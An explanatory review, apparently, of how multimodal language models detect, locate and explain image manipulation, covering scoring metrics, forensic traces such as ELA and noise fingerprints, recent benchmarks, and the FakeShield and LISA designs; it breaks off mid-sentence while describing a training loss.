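# How well multimodal language models explain and locate image manipulation

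## What does image forensics measure, and what does a language model add?

Image forensics studies whether a digital picture still shows what the camera recorded and, if not, where it was changed. The field has mostly relied on statistics. Cameras, file formats and editing programs leave faint regularities in the pixel values, and a break in those regularities can reveal an edit that the eye misses. Since about 2024, researchers have also used multimodal language models (MLLMs), which are language models that also take images as input. After suitable training, an MLLM can classify a picture as authentic or manipulated, mark a region as altered and give reasons in ordinary sentences. The reasons and the marked region are separate outputs, so a convincing explanation can accompany a mark in the wrong place.

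### Kinds of manipulation, and three tasks

Splicing pastes part of one photograph into another. Copy-move duplicates a region within a single photograph, for instance to thicken a crowd or cover something with nearby grass. Removal deletes an object and fills the hole. All three are older than generative AI and need only a program like Photoshop. Face editing changes a person's features, expression or identity. In AI inpainting, a user masks off a region and a generative model fills it with new content, often from a typed instruction. *FakeShield* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the first system to locate and explain such edits with an MLLM, groups them into Photoshop edits, deepfakes and AI editing because the visible damage differs. A pasted object may have bad edges, an altered face may be blurred in places, and text rendered by a generator may contain disordered characters. A picture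 generated as a whole is a separate case because it has no original part to compare with an altered one.

Detection means deciding whether an image as a whole is authentic or manipulated. Localisation produces a mask, a map the size of the image that labels each pixel as altered or unaltered. Explanation means stating in words what is wrong and where. If someone adds a boat to a photograph of a lake, the right outputs are the verdict "manipulated", a mask covering the boat, and perhaps a remark that the boat has no reflection.

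### How researchers score a verdict and a mask

Researchers measure detection by counting the pictures a system classifies correctly. If the system outputs a continuous score, they often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen manipulated picture scores higher than a randomly chosen authentic one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

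Masks need more care, because most of a typical picture is unaltered. Take an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with an alteration of 100 by 100. Ten thousand of its million pixels are altered. A system that marks nothing at all labels the other 990,000 correctly and so reaches 99% pixel accuracy without finding anything. The usual measures therefore ignore the pixels that a system rightly leaves alone. Write TP for the altered pixels inside the predicted mask, FP for the unaltered pixels inside it, and FN for the altered pixels outside it. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that the predicted and true regions share, divided by the area that either covers:

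IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Pixel F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the marked pixels that are altered, and recall, the share of the altered pixels that the mask covers:

precision = TP / (TP + FP), recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

If the system predicts a 150 by 150 pixel square that contains the whole alteration, TP is 10,000, FP is 12,500 and FN is 0. IoU is 10,000 / 22,500, or 0.44. Recall is 1 and precision is 0.44, so F1 is 20,000 / 32,500, or 0.62. Pixel accuracy is 98.75%, slightly worse than for the empty mask. The table compares this prediction with others for the same image.

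| Predicted mask | IoU | Pixel F1 | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing marked | 0 | 0 | 99.00% |
| 150 × 150 square containing the alteration | 0.44 | 0.62 | 98.75% |
| 100 × 100 square, 50 pixels too far to one side | 0.33 | 0.50 | 99.00% |
| Every pixel marked | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.00% |

For a single mask, F1 and IoU carry the same information, since F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). F1 is higher except at 0 and 1, where the two are equal, so one paper's F1 is not comparable with another paper's IoU. Many papers also report an image-level F1 for detection, which counts whole images instead of pixels, alongside the pixel-level F1 for localisation.

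Over a test set of N images there are two ways to combine the results. Per-image IoU is the mean of the separate scores, while cumulative IoU pools all the pixels first:

per-image IoU = (1/N) × Σ TPᵢ / (TPᵢ + FPᵢ + FNᵢ)

cumulative IoU = Σ TPᵢ / Σ (TPᵢ + FPᵢ + FNᵢ)

The choice can change the score a great deal. If a system misses the 100 by 100 alteration completely but marks a 500 by 500 alteration in a second image perfectly, its per-image IoU is 0.50. Its cumulative IoU is 250,000 / 260,000, or 0.96, because the larger alteration has 25 times as many pixels. An authentic image has no altered pixels, so if the system marks none, the per-image formula becomes zero divided by zero, and the evaluators have to choose a value or leave the image out.

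Some systems output bounding boxes before they output a mask. *ForgeryVCR* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores these boxes directly, by matching predicted boxes to true boxes one to one and averaging the IoU of the pairs.

### Two kinds of evidence

A forensic trace is a measurable statistical mark left by a camera, compression or editing. JPEG compression, for example, processes a picture in squares of 8 by 8 pixels, whose borders leave a grid too faint to see. An object pasted from another JPEG file carries its own grid, and if the forger places it at an arbitrary position, the two grids have only a 1 in 64 chance of lining up. *TruFor* (Guillaro, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2022) shows a composite in which the misalignment appears inside the pasted area but not in a genuine area of the same picture.

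A semantic inconsistency is something in the depicted scene that looks wrong, such as a pedestrian whose shadow falls to the left in a street where every other shadow falls to the right. Finding it requires some knowledge of light and streets, but no pixel statistics.

An edited image may show one kind of evidence without the other. A careful forger may paint the right shadow but leave the grid broken. Social networks compress and resize uploaded pictures, which can erase the grid while a wrong shadow stays visible. Some flaws fall between the two kinds, such as a ragged outline or a patch of lower resolution. Xu and colleagues call these "pixel-level" clues, but they are not statistical traces, because a person can see them without measuring anything.

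### Error level analysis

Many tools make traces visible. Wang and colleagues compared eight as aids for an MLLM and kept three: error level analysis, a learned noise fingerprint and the Fourier spectrum. They dropped filters for camera colour patterns and fine texture because the output looked like static, and maps of JPEG's block frequencies because the maps were almost black.

Error level analysis (ELA) examines compression history. Neal Krawetz presented a set of photo-analysis algorithms, ELA among them, at the Black Hat security conference in August 2007, according to FotoForensics' *Frequently Asked Questions*, the help page of a website that offers such tools to the public. ELA relies on the fact that JPEG discards detail at every save, but less each time, until further saves change nothing. The tool resaves the picture once at a known quality q and displays the difference:

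E(x, y) = | I(x, y) − I_q(x, y) |

Here I is the picture and I_q is the resaved copy. In an untouched photograph, all the 8 by 8 squares should change by similar amounts. A region with a different history changes more or less than its surroundings, so it appears as a brighter or darker patch.

Reading an ELA map takes judgement, because edges come out bright and plain surfaces dark in any photograph. The rule in FotoForensics' *Tutorial* is therefore to compare edges with edges and surfaces with surfaces. In one example, a stock photograph of a dancer, the background is black under ELA and the figure is not, and the tutorial concludes that somebody brightened the white backdrop. That may well be right, but a plain white wall comes out dark anyway. Harmless processing can also mislead. Shrinking a picture can brighten its edges under ELA, and so can saving it in an Adobe program, which sharpens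 automatically. After enough resaves, the whole map goes black.

Mandala (2026) measured these limits in *Format-Controlled Multi-Scale JPEG Compression Response Analysis* by feeding ELA statistics to a conventional classifier. On JPEG pictures from CASIA v2, a standard collection of spliced and copy-moved photographs, ELA gave an AUC of 0.81 at a single quality level and 0.99 with seven levels combined. The same approach, with extra features added, scored 0.499, which is chance level, on a different collection of copy-move forgeries in which the duplicated region had the same compression history as its surroundings. When Mandala recompressed all of CASIA v2 at quality 75 or 85, the AUC fell from 0.97 to about 0.84. ELA is also uninformative for a picture that has never been a JPEG, because there is no JPEG compression history to measure.

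Mandala also found a flaw in CASIA v2. About 60% of its manipulated pictures are TIFF files and none of its authentic ones are, so a detector that reads only the file type reaches an AUC of 0.80. This matters for language models too, because Xu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both train on CASIA v2. Their models do not read the file extension, but TIFF and JPEG pictures can still differ in their compression traces after decoding.

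### Noise residuals

A noise residual is what remains of a picture after a filter has removed the scene. The simplest way to get one is to denoise the picture and subtract the result from the original. Most of what is left looks like grain, but part of it comes from the camera. Small manufacturing defects give each sensor its own fixed pattern, called photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU), and a region where the pattern is missing probably came from somewhere else. *Noiseprint* (Cozzolino and Verdoliva, 2018) explains that a good estimate of the pattern requires many pictures from the same camera, which an investigator often lacks. The pattern is also very weak, and traces of the scene left in the residual can hide it in saturated, dark or heavily textured areas.

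Noiseprint extracts traces of the camera *model* rather than the individual camera. Cozzolino and Verdoliva trained a network on pairs of small patches to produce similar outputs when both patches came from the same camera model and the same position in the frame, and different outputs otherwise. Position matters because the traces, most obviously the JPEG grid, vary across the frame. The trained network needs only the suspect picture. It outputs an image-sized pattern in which a spliced region often stands out, sometimes clearly enough to spot by eye.

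Guillaro and colleagues extended the idea in Noiseprint++, which also separates patches by editing history, using 512 combinations of resizing, compression and changes of brightness or contrast. The fingerprint is still fragile. On 1,000 manipulated pictures that the team made, Noiseprint++ alone reached a pixel F1 of 0.88. Resizing the pictures cut this to 0.67, and resizing and recompressing them cut it to 0.44. Messaging apps typically resize and recompress the pictures they forward.

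### The Fourier spectrum

The Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of waves, and the spectrum shows how much energy each wave carries. Any pattern that repeats at a fixed spacing appears as a bright peak. These peaks are useful for detecting generated images. Many generative models compute a small grid of numbers and then enlarge it to full size. *Beyond Spectral Peaks* (Mandelli, Vila-Portela et al., 2025) describes peaks at periods of 4, 8 or 16 pixels, which researchers generally attribute to that enlargement. The paper tests a deliberately simple detector that only averages the energy at such frequencies. With its threshold set for 5% false alarms, the period-8 version detected every Midjourney image and 98.5% of DALL·E 3 images, but only 30% of Starry AI images.

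All of those pictures were uncompressed, because JPEG's 8 by 8 grid produces a regular pattern in the spectrum that can hide a generator's peaks. Resizing or rotation leaves similar marks. Sources disagree about how common the peaks are. *From Detection to Localization* (2026) describes them as weak or absent in diffusion models (generators that build a picture by removing noise step by step), including Midjourney and DALL-E. That is a remark in a literature review, while Mandelli and colleagues took measurements, so their account seems safer for uncompressed files. It is less safe for pictures in circulation, which are often compressed or resized. In *Benchmarking Spatial, Spectral, and Self-Supervised Cues for Face Forgery Detection*, Cunha, Sotomaior and colleagues (2026) trained the same network once on face photographs and once on their spectra alone. Compression, resizing and blurring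 lowered the AUC from 0.88 to 0.61 for the photographs, and from 0.69 to 0.52, close to chance, for the spectra. However, *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) documents excess energy at the highest frequencies of pictures rebuilt by Stable Diffusion's decoder, and a visible part of it survives JPEG compression at quality 60.

A more basic difficulty for localisation is that the spectrum describes the whole picture at once, so a peak does not show where its source lies. AI inpainting makes this worse because many systems compress the entire picture into a compact code and then rebuild all of it, including the parts the user never touched. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) found that this process shifts the spectrum outside the edited region as well. A detector can therefore correctly report that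 a generative model processed the file without identifying which object is new.

### A specialist detector

A specialist detector is a network built to find forensic traces, and it outputs a score or a mask but no text. TruFor, by Guillaro and colleagues, is a well-known example. It extracts the Noiseprint++ pattern, then passes the pattern and the colour picture through two parallel branches that exchange information. One decoder uses the combined features to produce an anomaly map, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. A second decoder produces a confidence map, which estimates where the anomaly map is likely to be right. The confidence map is needed because authentic pictures also contain statistically odd patches, which would otherwise cause many false alarms. A small classifier then combines both maps into one integrity score for the picture.

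On seven test sets, TruFor averaged an AUC of 0.86 and an accuracy of 78% for detection. Its localisation score depends heavily on the cut-off used to turn the anomaly map into a mask. The average pixel F1 was 0.79 with the best cut-off for each picture and 0.70 with a fixed cut-off of 0.5. The second figure is more realistic, because finding the best cut-off requires the true mask. Results also vary widely between test sets. *Hypothesis-Evidence Interaction for Localizing Open-Ended Image Forgeries* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that TruFor's F1 is 0.82 on CASIA v1 and 0.35 on NIST16, both collections of conventional edits, and 0.38 on AutoSplice, a collection of AI edits. TruFor cannot detect fully generated pictures.

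### What language is for

Language models were brought in mainly because specialist detectors do not give reasons. Xu and colleagues point out that existing detectors are too inaccurate to use without human review, yet the reviewer receives only a probability and a mask and has to analyse the picture again from scratch. TruFor's confidence map helps a little by showing where to trust the result, but it does not show why. Researchers often do not know what a detector relies on either. Many had thought that spectral peaks were a main cue in generated pictures, but when Mandelli and colleagues erased the peaks, only one of the five neural detectors that had been working well lost more than 30% of its detection rate on average. A written explanation that mentions a shadow, for example, at least gives the reviewer something definite to check.

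Xu and colleagues also complained that most specialist tools handle one family of manipulation, so the user has to guess how a picture was altered before choosing a tool. They hoped that the broad knowledge a language model picks up in training would apply across families.

An MLLM has three main parts. The vision encoder divides the image into patches and turns them into vectors, or lists of numbers. The projection layer converts these vectors into image tokens, which have the same form as the vectors that stand for words. The language model takes in the image tokens and the user's question and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

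Adapting such a model to forensics means further training on examples, or fine-tuning. Adjusting every weight of a large model is expensive, so most groups use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For each chosen weight matrix W, LoRA leaves W frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds on:

W′ = W + (α / r) × BA

B has r columns, A has r rows, and α is a fixed scaling factor. If W is 5,120 by 5,120 and r is 128, training adjusts 1.3 million numbers, about 5% as many as the 26.2 million in W. Xu and colleagues used r = 128 on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-v1.5. In the first stage of training, Wang and colleagues used r = 32 on the much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B and adapted the vision encoder and projection layer along with the language model. Whether the encoder is trained matters in any such system, because the language model receives the picture only through the encoder.

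The written explanation needs a score of its own. Xu and colleagues use cosine semantic similarity (CSS). A separate language network turns the generated explanation into a vector u and a reference explanation into a vector v, and CSS is the cosine of the angle between them:

CSS = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

Texts with nearly the same meaning should score close to 1, and unrelated texts much lower. But the formula compares only the two texts and doesn't use the picture.

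## How well do general-purpose models spot and locate manipulation?

General-purpose MLLMs such as GPT-5 and Gemini have no forensic fine-tuning, so their scores show what broad training achieves on its own. Early benchmarks mostly tested detection. *FakeBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models on 3,000 real images and 3,000 fully AI-generated ones. Some questions had a one-word answer, and others asked the model to justify a verdict or discuss one aspect of the image, such as its texture. GPT-4V came first in detection with 78.03% correct, slightly ahead of 34 human participants, who averaged 74.51% on a sample of 400 images. Because half the images were real, a model that called every image real would score 50%. GPT-4V recognised 96.20% of the real images but only 59.87% of the fakes. Claude 3 Haiku was more lopsided, recognising 98.87% of the real images and 5.13% of the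 fakes.

*Forensics-Bench* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 63,292 multiple-choice questions about edited and generated material, including video. LLaVA-NEXT-34B, an open model, did best with 66.7%. GPT-4o scored 57.9%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 48.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33.8%, largely because these commercial models often did not give a definite answer. For localisation, models had to pick the correct mask or box from a short list, in which the wrong masks were randomly distorted copies of the correct one. Most models did worse at this than at telling real from fake, even though choosing a mask is much easier than drawing one. Ordinary photo edits were a small part of the test, and the supplement lists only 200 mask questions each for splicing, copy-move and removal.

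### Faces from recent image generators

Since then, both the detectors and the generators have improved. *Beyond Generation* (Salamon, Franqueira and Li, 2026) tested six MLLMs on 50 photographs of faces and 350 faces made by seven generators that ranked near the top of a public leaderboard in December 2025. The MLLMs judged single images and also picked the fake from pairs of faces. Guessing gives 50% on the pairs, and the paper uses the same baseline for single images.

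| Model | Single image | Real and fake side by side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.8% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 | 69.5% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5 | 64.5% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 62.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.3% | 61.3% |
| Seed 1.6 | 56.8% | 55.7% |

GPT-5.2's 78.8% is almost the same as GPT-4V's score on FakeBench, but the fakes are about two years newer, so comparing the scores is a poor way to measure progress. Accuracy on single images varied widely by generator, averaging 80.6% across the six models for Flux.2 Pro and 50.4% for Gemini 3. Models were not consistently better on images from their own developer's generators. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 87.9% on Flux.2 Pro and 72.1% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5.

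Gemini 2.5 did much worse when shown a real photograph beside the fake. When the fake came from Gemini 3, it chose correctly only 21.3% of the time. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so Gemini 2.5 was probably detecting a real difference between the pictures but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. One auditor checked the written justifications for ten images and found no invented artefacts. Salamon and colleagues note that newer versions of the models have come out since the tests. Every fake in the study is a complete synthetic portrait, so the results do not show how well the models locate manipulation within an image.

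### Forged academic images

*AEGIS* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests detection and localisation together on figures from scientific papers. The researchers took panels, including charts, diagrams, medical scans and micrographs, from more than 4,000 open-access biomedical papers and used 25 generative models to forge new versions. Of the 8,210 forgeries, the models generated 3,121 from a rewritten caption alone and 2,274 using a genuine image as a reference. The other 2,815 are partial forgeries, in which a model refilled or edited one region of a genuine panel. The collection also has 1,795 authentic images. Human reviewers threw out 29% of the generated pictures for poor quality.

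The benchmark has four tasks. In the first, the model says whether an image is authentic, partly forged or wholly forged, or answers "Not Sure". In the second, it judges whether the text in an image shows traces of AI generation. In the third, it sees the caption and a red highlight over the edited region, and classifies the edit as an insertion, a removal or an alteration. In the fourth, it draws boxes around the forged regions. The table gives accuracy for people and for seven of the 25 MLLMs.

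| Model | Extent of forgery | AI traces in lettering | Type of edit | Boxes cover the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 44.20% | 76.14% | 68.01% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 64.37% | 84.74% | 48.54% | 39.14% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.34% | 83.57% | 44.55% | 25.93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.29% | 81.96% | 44.80% | 47.42% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.99% | 76.43% | 60.07% | 46.87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.36% | 58.76% | 44.80% | 27.41% |
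| Doubao-Seed-1.6-flash | 29.26% | 60.67% | 35.89% | 52.36% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 18.57% | 41.71% | 32.65% | 51.01% |

The best MLLM result is Gemini 3 Pro Preview's 84.74% on lettering. One would expect a language model to do well here, because garbled or misspelt labels are visible flaws and recognising them takes reading ability more than forensic measurement. Zhang and colleagues compare this figure with 79.54% for AIDE, the most accurate of nine expert models at separating authentic images from forged ones. Six of the nine, including AIDE, are specialist detectors, and the other three combine a detector with a language model.

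The two percentages come from different tasks, so they do not show whether MLLMs are better or worse than specialists. Even the scores in the table's first column are not directly comparable with AIDE's, because the MLLMs had to distinguish partial from complete forgeries and AIDE did not.

AIDE's accuracy is also less impressive than it looks. If the test used the whole collection, a detector that called every image forged would be right 82% of the time. Its macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 for authentic images and the F1 for forged ones, would be only 0.45. AIDE's was 0.447, which suggests that it labelled nearly everything forged. DDA, another specialist, had a lower accuracy of 74.19% but a higher macro-F1 of 0.67, so it is probably the more useful detector.

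Blurring, JPEG compression and rescaling sharply reduced the specialist models' accuracy, while the MLLMs stayed comparatively stable. This fits with MLLMs relying more on visible flaws than on faint traces. Both kinds of model did better on charts and diagrams than on dense images such as stained tissue, and better on complete forgeries than on partial ones. Average accuracy was below 30% on images from four of the generators, including Nano Banana Pro.

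Asking the models to reason step by step improved their results on most tasks but made them worse at naming the type of edit. Showing them a few solved examples helped with the extent of forgery and the lettering, but also made them worse at naming the type of edit.

All the forgeries in AEGIS are synthetic, because the team found only three documented cases of AI-generated images in real papers. Five experts rated the synthetic images about as credible as the real cases, but the comparison is weak because there were so few real cases.

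### How well do they locate the edit?

The last column of the table needs some care. AEGIS counts an image as correctly localised if the model's boxes cover at least half of every altered region:

|P ∩ Gᵢ| / |Gᵢ| ≥ 0.5 for every altered region Gᵢ

P is the combined area of the predicted boxes. The rule resembles recall and doesn't penalise marking too much, so a single box around the entire picture always passes, however low its IoU. A companion measure penalises surplus boxes, but only by their number, regardless of their size.

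Only Doubao-Seed-1.6-flash and LLaVA-NeXT-34B exceed 50% under this generous rule. LLaVA-NeXT-34B did worse than chance on the yes-or-no question about lettering, so its 51.01% seems more likely to come from drawing large boxes than from forensic skill. In a sample of GPT-5.1's errors, Zhang and colleagues found that the model tended to draw too few boxes and make them too large.

The MLLMs in AEGIS did not produce masks. Two of the expert models, FakeShield and SIDA, did, and both include a fine-tuned language model. FakeShield reached an IoU of 0.30 and SIDA reached 0.04. The paper also reports a pixel F1 of 0.69 for FakeShield, which is impossible under the usual definition because a mean IoU of 0.30 limits the mean F1 to 0.46. The reported F1 may be an average over altered and unaltered pixels, which would raise it because unaltered pixels are easier to classify.

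The best figures for masks from untuned models come from Zuo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Forgery Detection Potential of Vanilla MLLMs*. Across seven collections of edited photographs and faces, GPT-5 averaged an IoU of 0.231 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.259. The researchers observed that the models often described the scene plausibly without identifying the edit. Several groups have tried to improve the results of such models without training them.

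### Inspecting the image block by block

The simplest approach is to improve the prompt. *REVEAL* (Praharaj, Butala and colleagues, 2025) lays a numbered three-by-three grid over the picture and tells the model to judge the whole scene and, if nothing looks wrong, to check the cells one at a time. A second prompt replaces the grid with a checklist of eight points, including shadows, reflections, perspective and edges, each of which the model scores from 1 to 5. The paper compares both prompts with a plain question about whether the image is real or fake.

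With the grid, GPT-4.1's detection accuracy on CASIA1+ (splicing and copy-move) rose from 0.83 to 0.92. On the other five test sets it fell:

- Columbia (splicing): 0.97 to 0.83
- deepfakes: 0.73 to 0.60
- IMD2020 (photo edits): 0.74 to 0.67
- Coverage (copy-move): 0.51 to 0.44
- AI edits: 0.62 to 0.60

Even the one gain is doubtful, because every accuracy the paper reports for a prompted model on CASIA1+ is a multiple of one twelfth, which suggests a very small sample. If the sample was 12 images, the gain is one more correct answer.

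The paper nevertheless concludes that structured prompts generally help, and the checklist results give some support for this. With the checklist, Gemini 2.0 Flash improved on five of the six sets, for instance from 0.62 to 0.87 on Columbia, and stayed level on Coverage. GPT-4.1 improved only on CASIA1+.

One of the paper's examples shows how a grid can hurt detection. A piece of another picture, showing a rubber duck and some tape, had been pasted into a photograph. Asked the plain question, GPT-4.1 noticed that the piece was badly blended and did not match the background. With the grid, it found nothing wrong in any cell and missed the splice. A mismatch between two parts of a picture is easy to miss when each part is inspected separately. Praharaj and colleagues measured only detection, so the grid's effect on localisation is unknown.

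### Routing by manipulation type

Zuo and colleagues built a pipeline, Foresee, that does produce masks. It works in four steps:

1. The MLLM assigns the image to one of four types: copy-move, deepfake, AI editing or other. Authentic images get a provisional type too.
2. The type selects a prompt that lists the traces to look for. For copy-move, a conventional algorithm also searches the picture for repeated texture and supplies a second image with the matches highlighted.
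3. The MLLM writes an explanation and a short description of the suspect area, such as "a heart-shaped doodle on the athlete's left hand".
4. GroundingDINO, a network that finds objects from a description, turns the phrase into a box, and SAM2, a version of the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general segmentation network, turns the box into a mask.

The mask therefore depends on the phrase, and if the MLLM describes the wrong object, the later steps will produce a clean mask of the wrong object. The table gives the IoU on each collection and includes FakeShield as the trained model for comparison.

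| Collection | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with Foresee | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro with Foresee | FakeShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA1+ | 0.334 | 0.433 | 0.352 | 0.441 | 0.540 |
| Columbia | 0.561 | 0.652 | 0.552 | 0.679 | 0.670 |
| Coverage | 0.100 | 0.334 | 0.106 | 0.337 | 0.165 |
| NIST16 | 0.246 | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.303 | 0.320 |
| IMD2020 | 0.341 | 0.415 | 0.387 | 0.459 | 0.500 |
| FaceApp | 0.011 | 0.138 | 0.103 | 0.211 | 0.140 |
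| OpenForensics | 0.026 | 0.048 | 0.097 | 0.085 | 0.059 |
| Mean | 0.231 | 0.345 | 0.259 | 0.359 | 0.342 |

These are large gains for a method without training, and they appear in every row except one. Gemini 2.5 Pro got slightly worse on OpenForensics, a collection of pictures with several swapped faces. The paper's claim to beat the best trained method on average depends on Coverage, where all the edits are copy-moves. Without that row, FakeShield averages 0.372, ahead of Foresee's 0.363 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.346 with GPT-5.

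Tests with parts of the pipeline removed help explain the Coverage result. With GPT-5, the full pipeline's IoU on Coverage was 0.334. It fell to 0.232 without the search for repeated texture and to 0.120 without the sorting by type. The most accurate conventional algorithm, which matches distinctive points across the picture, scored 0.276 without a language model. Much of Foresee's advantage on copy-move therefore comes from a measurement that the MLLM could not make itself.

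Sorting by type also helped on other kinds of edit, raising GPT-5's IoU on NIST16 from 0.232 to 0.392. The masks are still poor for faces, where the best IoU on FaceApp is 0.211.

Foresee's detection results are harder to use because they may mix AUC with accuracy. The paper labels them AUC, but most of the values for the trained systems are identical to accuracies reported in REVEAL.

### Mining regions from the model's attention

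Foresee asks the model to name the suspicious area. Chen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Judge*, instead derive candidate regions from the model's internal activity. Each time an MLLM writes a token, it weights the earlier tokens, including the image tokens, by how much they should influence the next one. These weights are called attention, and the model has many sets of them, or heads. The method runs the model on the original picture and again on a blurred copy, with the answer text held fixed. For each image token v it then computes

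Δ(v) = max(0, A_original(v) − A_blurred(v))

where A is the average attention that the answer's tokens give to v. A high value means that the attention depended on fine detail, which is where small artefacts would be. The method averages the results from up to 20 heads, keeps the strongest 15% of the image tokens and groups neighbouring ones into at most three regions.

The model then examines the regions one at a time, while the method shifts some of the model's attention from the text it has already written to the region being examined. The method discards weak and duplicate observations and gives the rest to the model as tentative clues. The model examines the whole image again before giving its verdict.

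On TriDF, a deepfake benchmark with labelled artefacts, detection accuracy changed as follows:

- InternVL-3.5-8B: 0.418 to 0.546
- InternVL-3.5-14B: 0.421 to 0.532
- MiMo-VL-7B: 0.565 to 0.609
- Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct: 0.621 to 0.641
- Qwen3.5-9B: 0.697 in both cases

The method helped the weakest models most and didn't help the strongest. For comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.731 without the method, GPT-5 0.657 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.624. Qwen3.5-9B did improve on a set of AI edits, from 0.489 to 0.613, but MiMo-VL-7B fell from 0.594 to 0.566 on the same set.

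Much of the improvement does not depend on the attention maps. When Chen, Ta and colleagues just told InternVL-3.5-8B to gather evidence before judging, its accuracy on TriDF rose from 0.418 to 0.511, about three quarters of the full gain. Letting the model propose its own regions gave 0.508, and having it always inspect the eyes, nose and mouth gave 0.518.

The mined regions made more difference to the explanations. The share of claimed artefacts that did not match the labels fell from 0.975 for the plain model to 0.855 with the instruction alone and 0.641 with the full method. Some of that drop comes from the model missing fewer forgeries, because the scoring counts every claim as unsupported when the model classifies a manipulated picture as authentic.

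It is still unclear whether the method improves localisation. The paper shows examples in which the regions overlap the edited parts of a face, but it reports no IoU. It also cautions that the regions suggest where to look but do not explain what caused the verdict. In one failure, the method picked out a blurred railway background that was part of the manipulation, but the model described the blur as possibly ordinary camera focus and classified the picture as authentic. The method also needs access to the attention weights, so outsiders can use it only on open models, not on GPT-5 or Gemini.

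## How does a fine-tuned model produce a verdict, a mask and an explanation?

The untuned pipelines pass a phrase or a highlighted region between networks that have had no forensic training. Fine-tuned systems also join several networks, but they learn the connections from images with known alterations. A language model outputs tokens, not pixels, so each system needs a separate part to draw the mask. The designs differ mainly in how the mask and the description depend on each other. In some, the description guides the mask, so a wrong description can put the mask in the wrong place, as it can in Foresee. In others, the mask feeds the language model, so a wrong mask can lead it to describe an unaltered region. Others compute both from the same internal features.

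### From photograph to description in FakeShield

FakeShield, by Xu and colleagues, has one module for detection and explanation and another for localisation. Suppose an AI editor added the boat to the lake photograph. A classifier in the detection module first assigns the photograph to one of FakeShield's three families of manipulation and outputs a domain tag, a sentence that names the suspected family. The tag indicates which kind of damage to look for, but it is not a verdict, because the classifier also tags authentic photographs.

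The language model receives the user's question, the tag and the image tokens, and writes its answer. With a hat marking anything that the system predicts, the steps are:

t̂ = G(I)

T = P(E(I))

Ô = LLM(question, t̂, T)

I is the photograph, G the tag classifier, E the vision encoder, P the projection layer and T the image tokens. The answer Ô contains the verdict, the location of the altered area and the reasons. For the lake photograph, Ô might identify the boat on the left as the altered part and mention the missing reflection. If the classifier wrongly tags the photograph as a deepfake, the language model receives a misleading hint.

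### From description to mask

The localisation module contains another language model, which Xu and colleagues call the tamper comprehension module. It takes the image tokens and the finished description and produces a short stock reply that includes a segmentation token.

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *LISA*, introduced this device for ordinary photographs, so that a user could ask for "the food with high Vitamin C" and get a mask. They added one new token to the language model's vocabulary. When the model outputs it, the system takes the vector that the model's last layer computed at that position, h̃_seg, and passes it through a small network γ. The result goes to SAM's decoder together with SAM's own features of the picture:

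h_seg = γ(h̃_seg)

M̂ = SAM_decoder(SAM_encoder(I), h_seg)

SAM normally needs a click or a box to show which object to outline, and here the vector h_seg serves that purpose. In the 7-billion-parameter LISA, γ reduces 4,096 numbers to 256, which are all that the language model contributes to the mask. Nobody specifies what these numbers should mean, but during training the error in the mask passes back through the decoder and γ into the language model, which gradually learns to put useful information into the vector.

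Qian, Yin and Dou (2024), in *Reasoning to Attend*, examined what the segmentation token's vector contains. They took its dot product with each image token's vector to map the patches that resemble it most. When a user asked which part of a deer serves for defence and attracting mates, the map was brightest on the antlers. It closely matched a map made from the word "antler" with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. The segmentation token therefore seems to work largely as a substitute for an object's name.

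Their numerical test only partly supports this. They gave an unmodified SAM the brightest points of the map as places to include and the dimmest as places to leave out. For SESAME, a successor to LISA, the points gave a cumulative IoU of 0.270, close to the token's 0.304. For LISA-7B, the points gave 0.301 and the token 0.484, so the vector must carry something that the map does not show. None of these pictures were forgeries, but a vector that mostly stands for an object's name should be better at locating an added boat than a patch of grass copied over more grass, because the patch has the same name as its surroundings.

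### What the two training losses reward

Xu and colleagues train each module with its own loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For the detection module it is

L_det = CE(Ô, O) + λ × CE(t̂, t)

O is the reference answer for the picture, t is the correct family and λ sets the weight of the tag. CE is cross-entropy. For the answer, it adds up a penalty for each token of the reference text:

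CE(Ô, O) = − Σₖ log p(oₖ | question, tag, T, o₁ … oₖ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the k-th reference token after seeing the earlier ones. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.61. For the tag, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct family. The verdict takes up only a few tokens of a long answer, so most of the first term comes from the description. This term rewards wording that matches the reference but doesn't compare the stated location with the true mask.

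The loss of the localisation module is

L_loc = CE(ŷ, y) + α × BCE(M̂, M) + β × Dice(M̂, M)

The first term teaches the module to give the stock reply y, so that the segmentation token appears where the system expects it. M is the true mask, and α and β are weights. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, scores every pixel separately, and Dice scores the overlap of the whole region:

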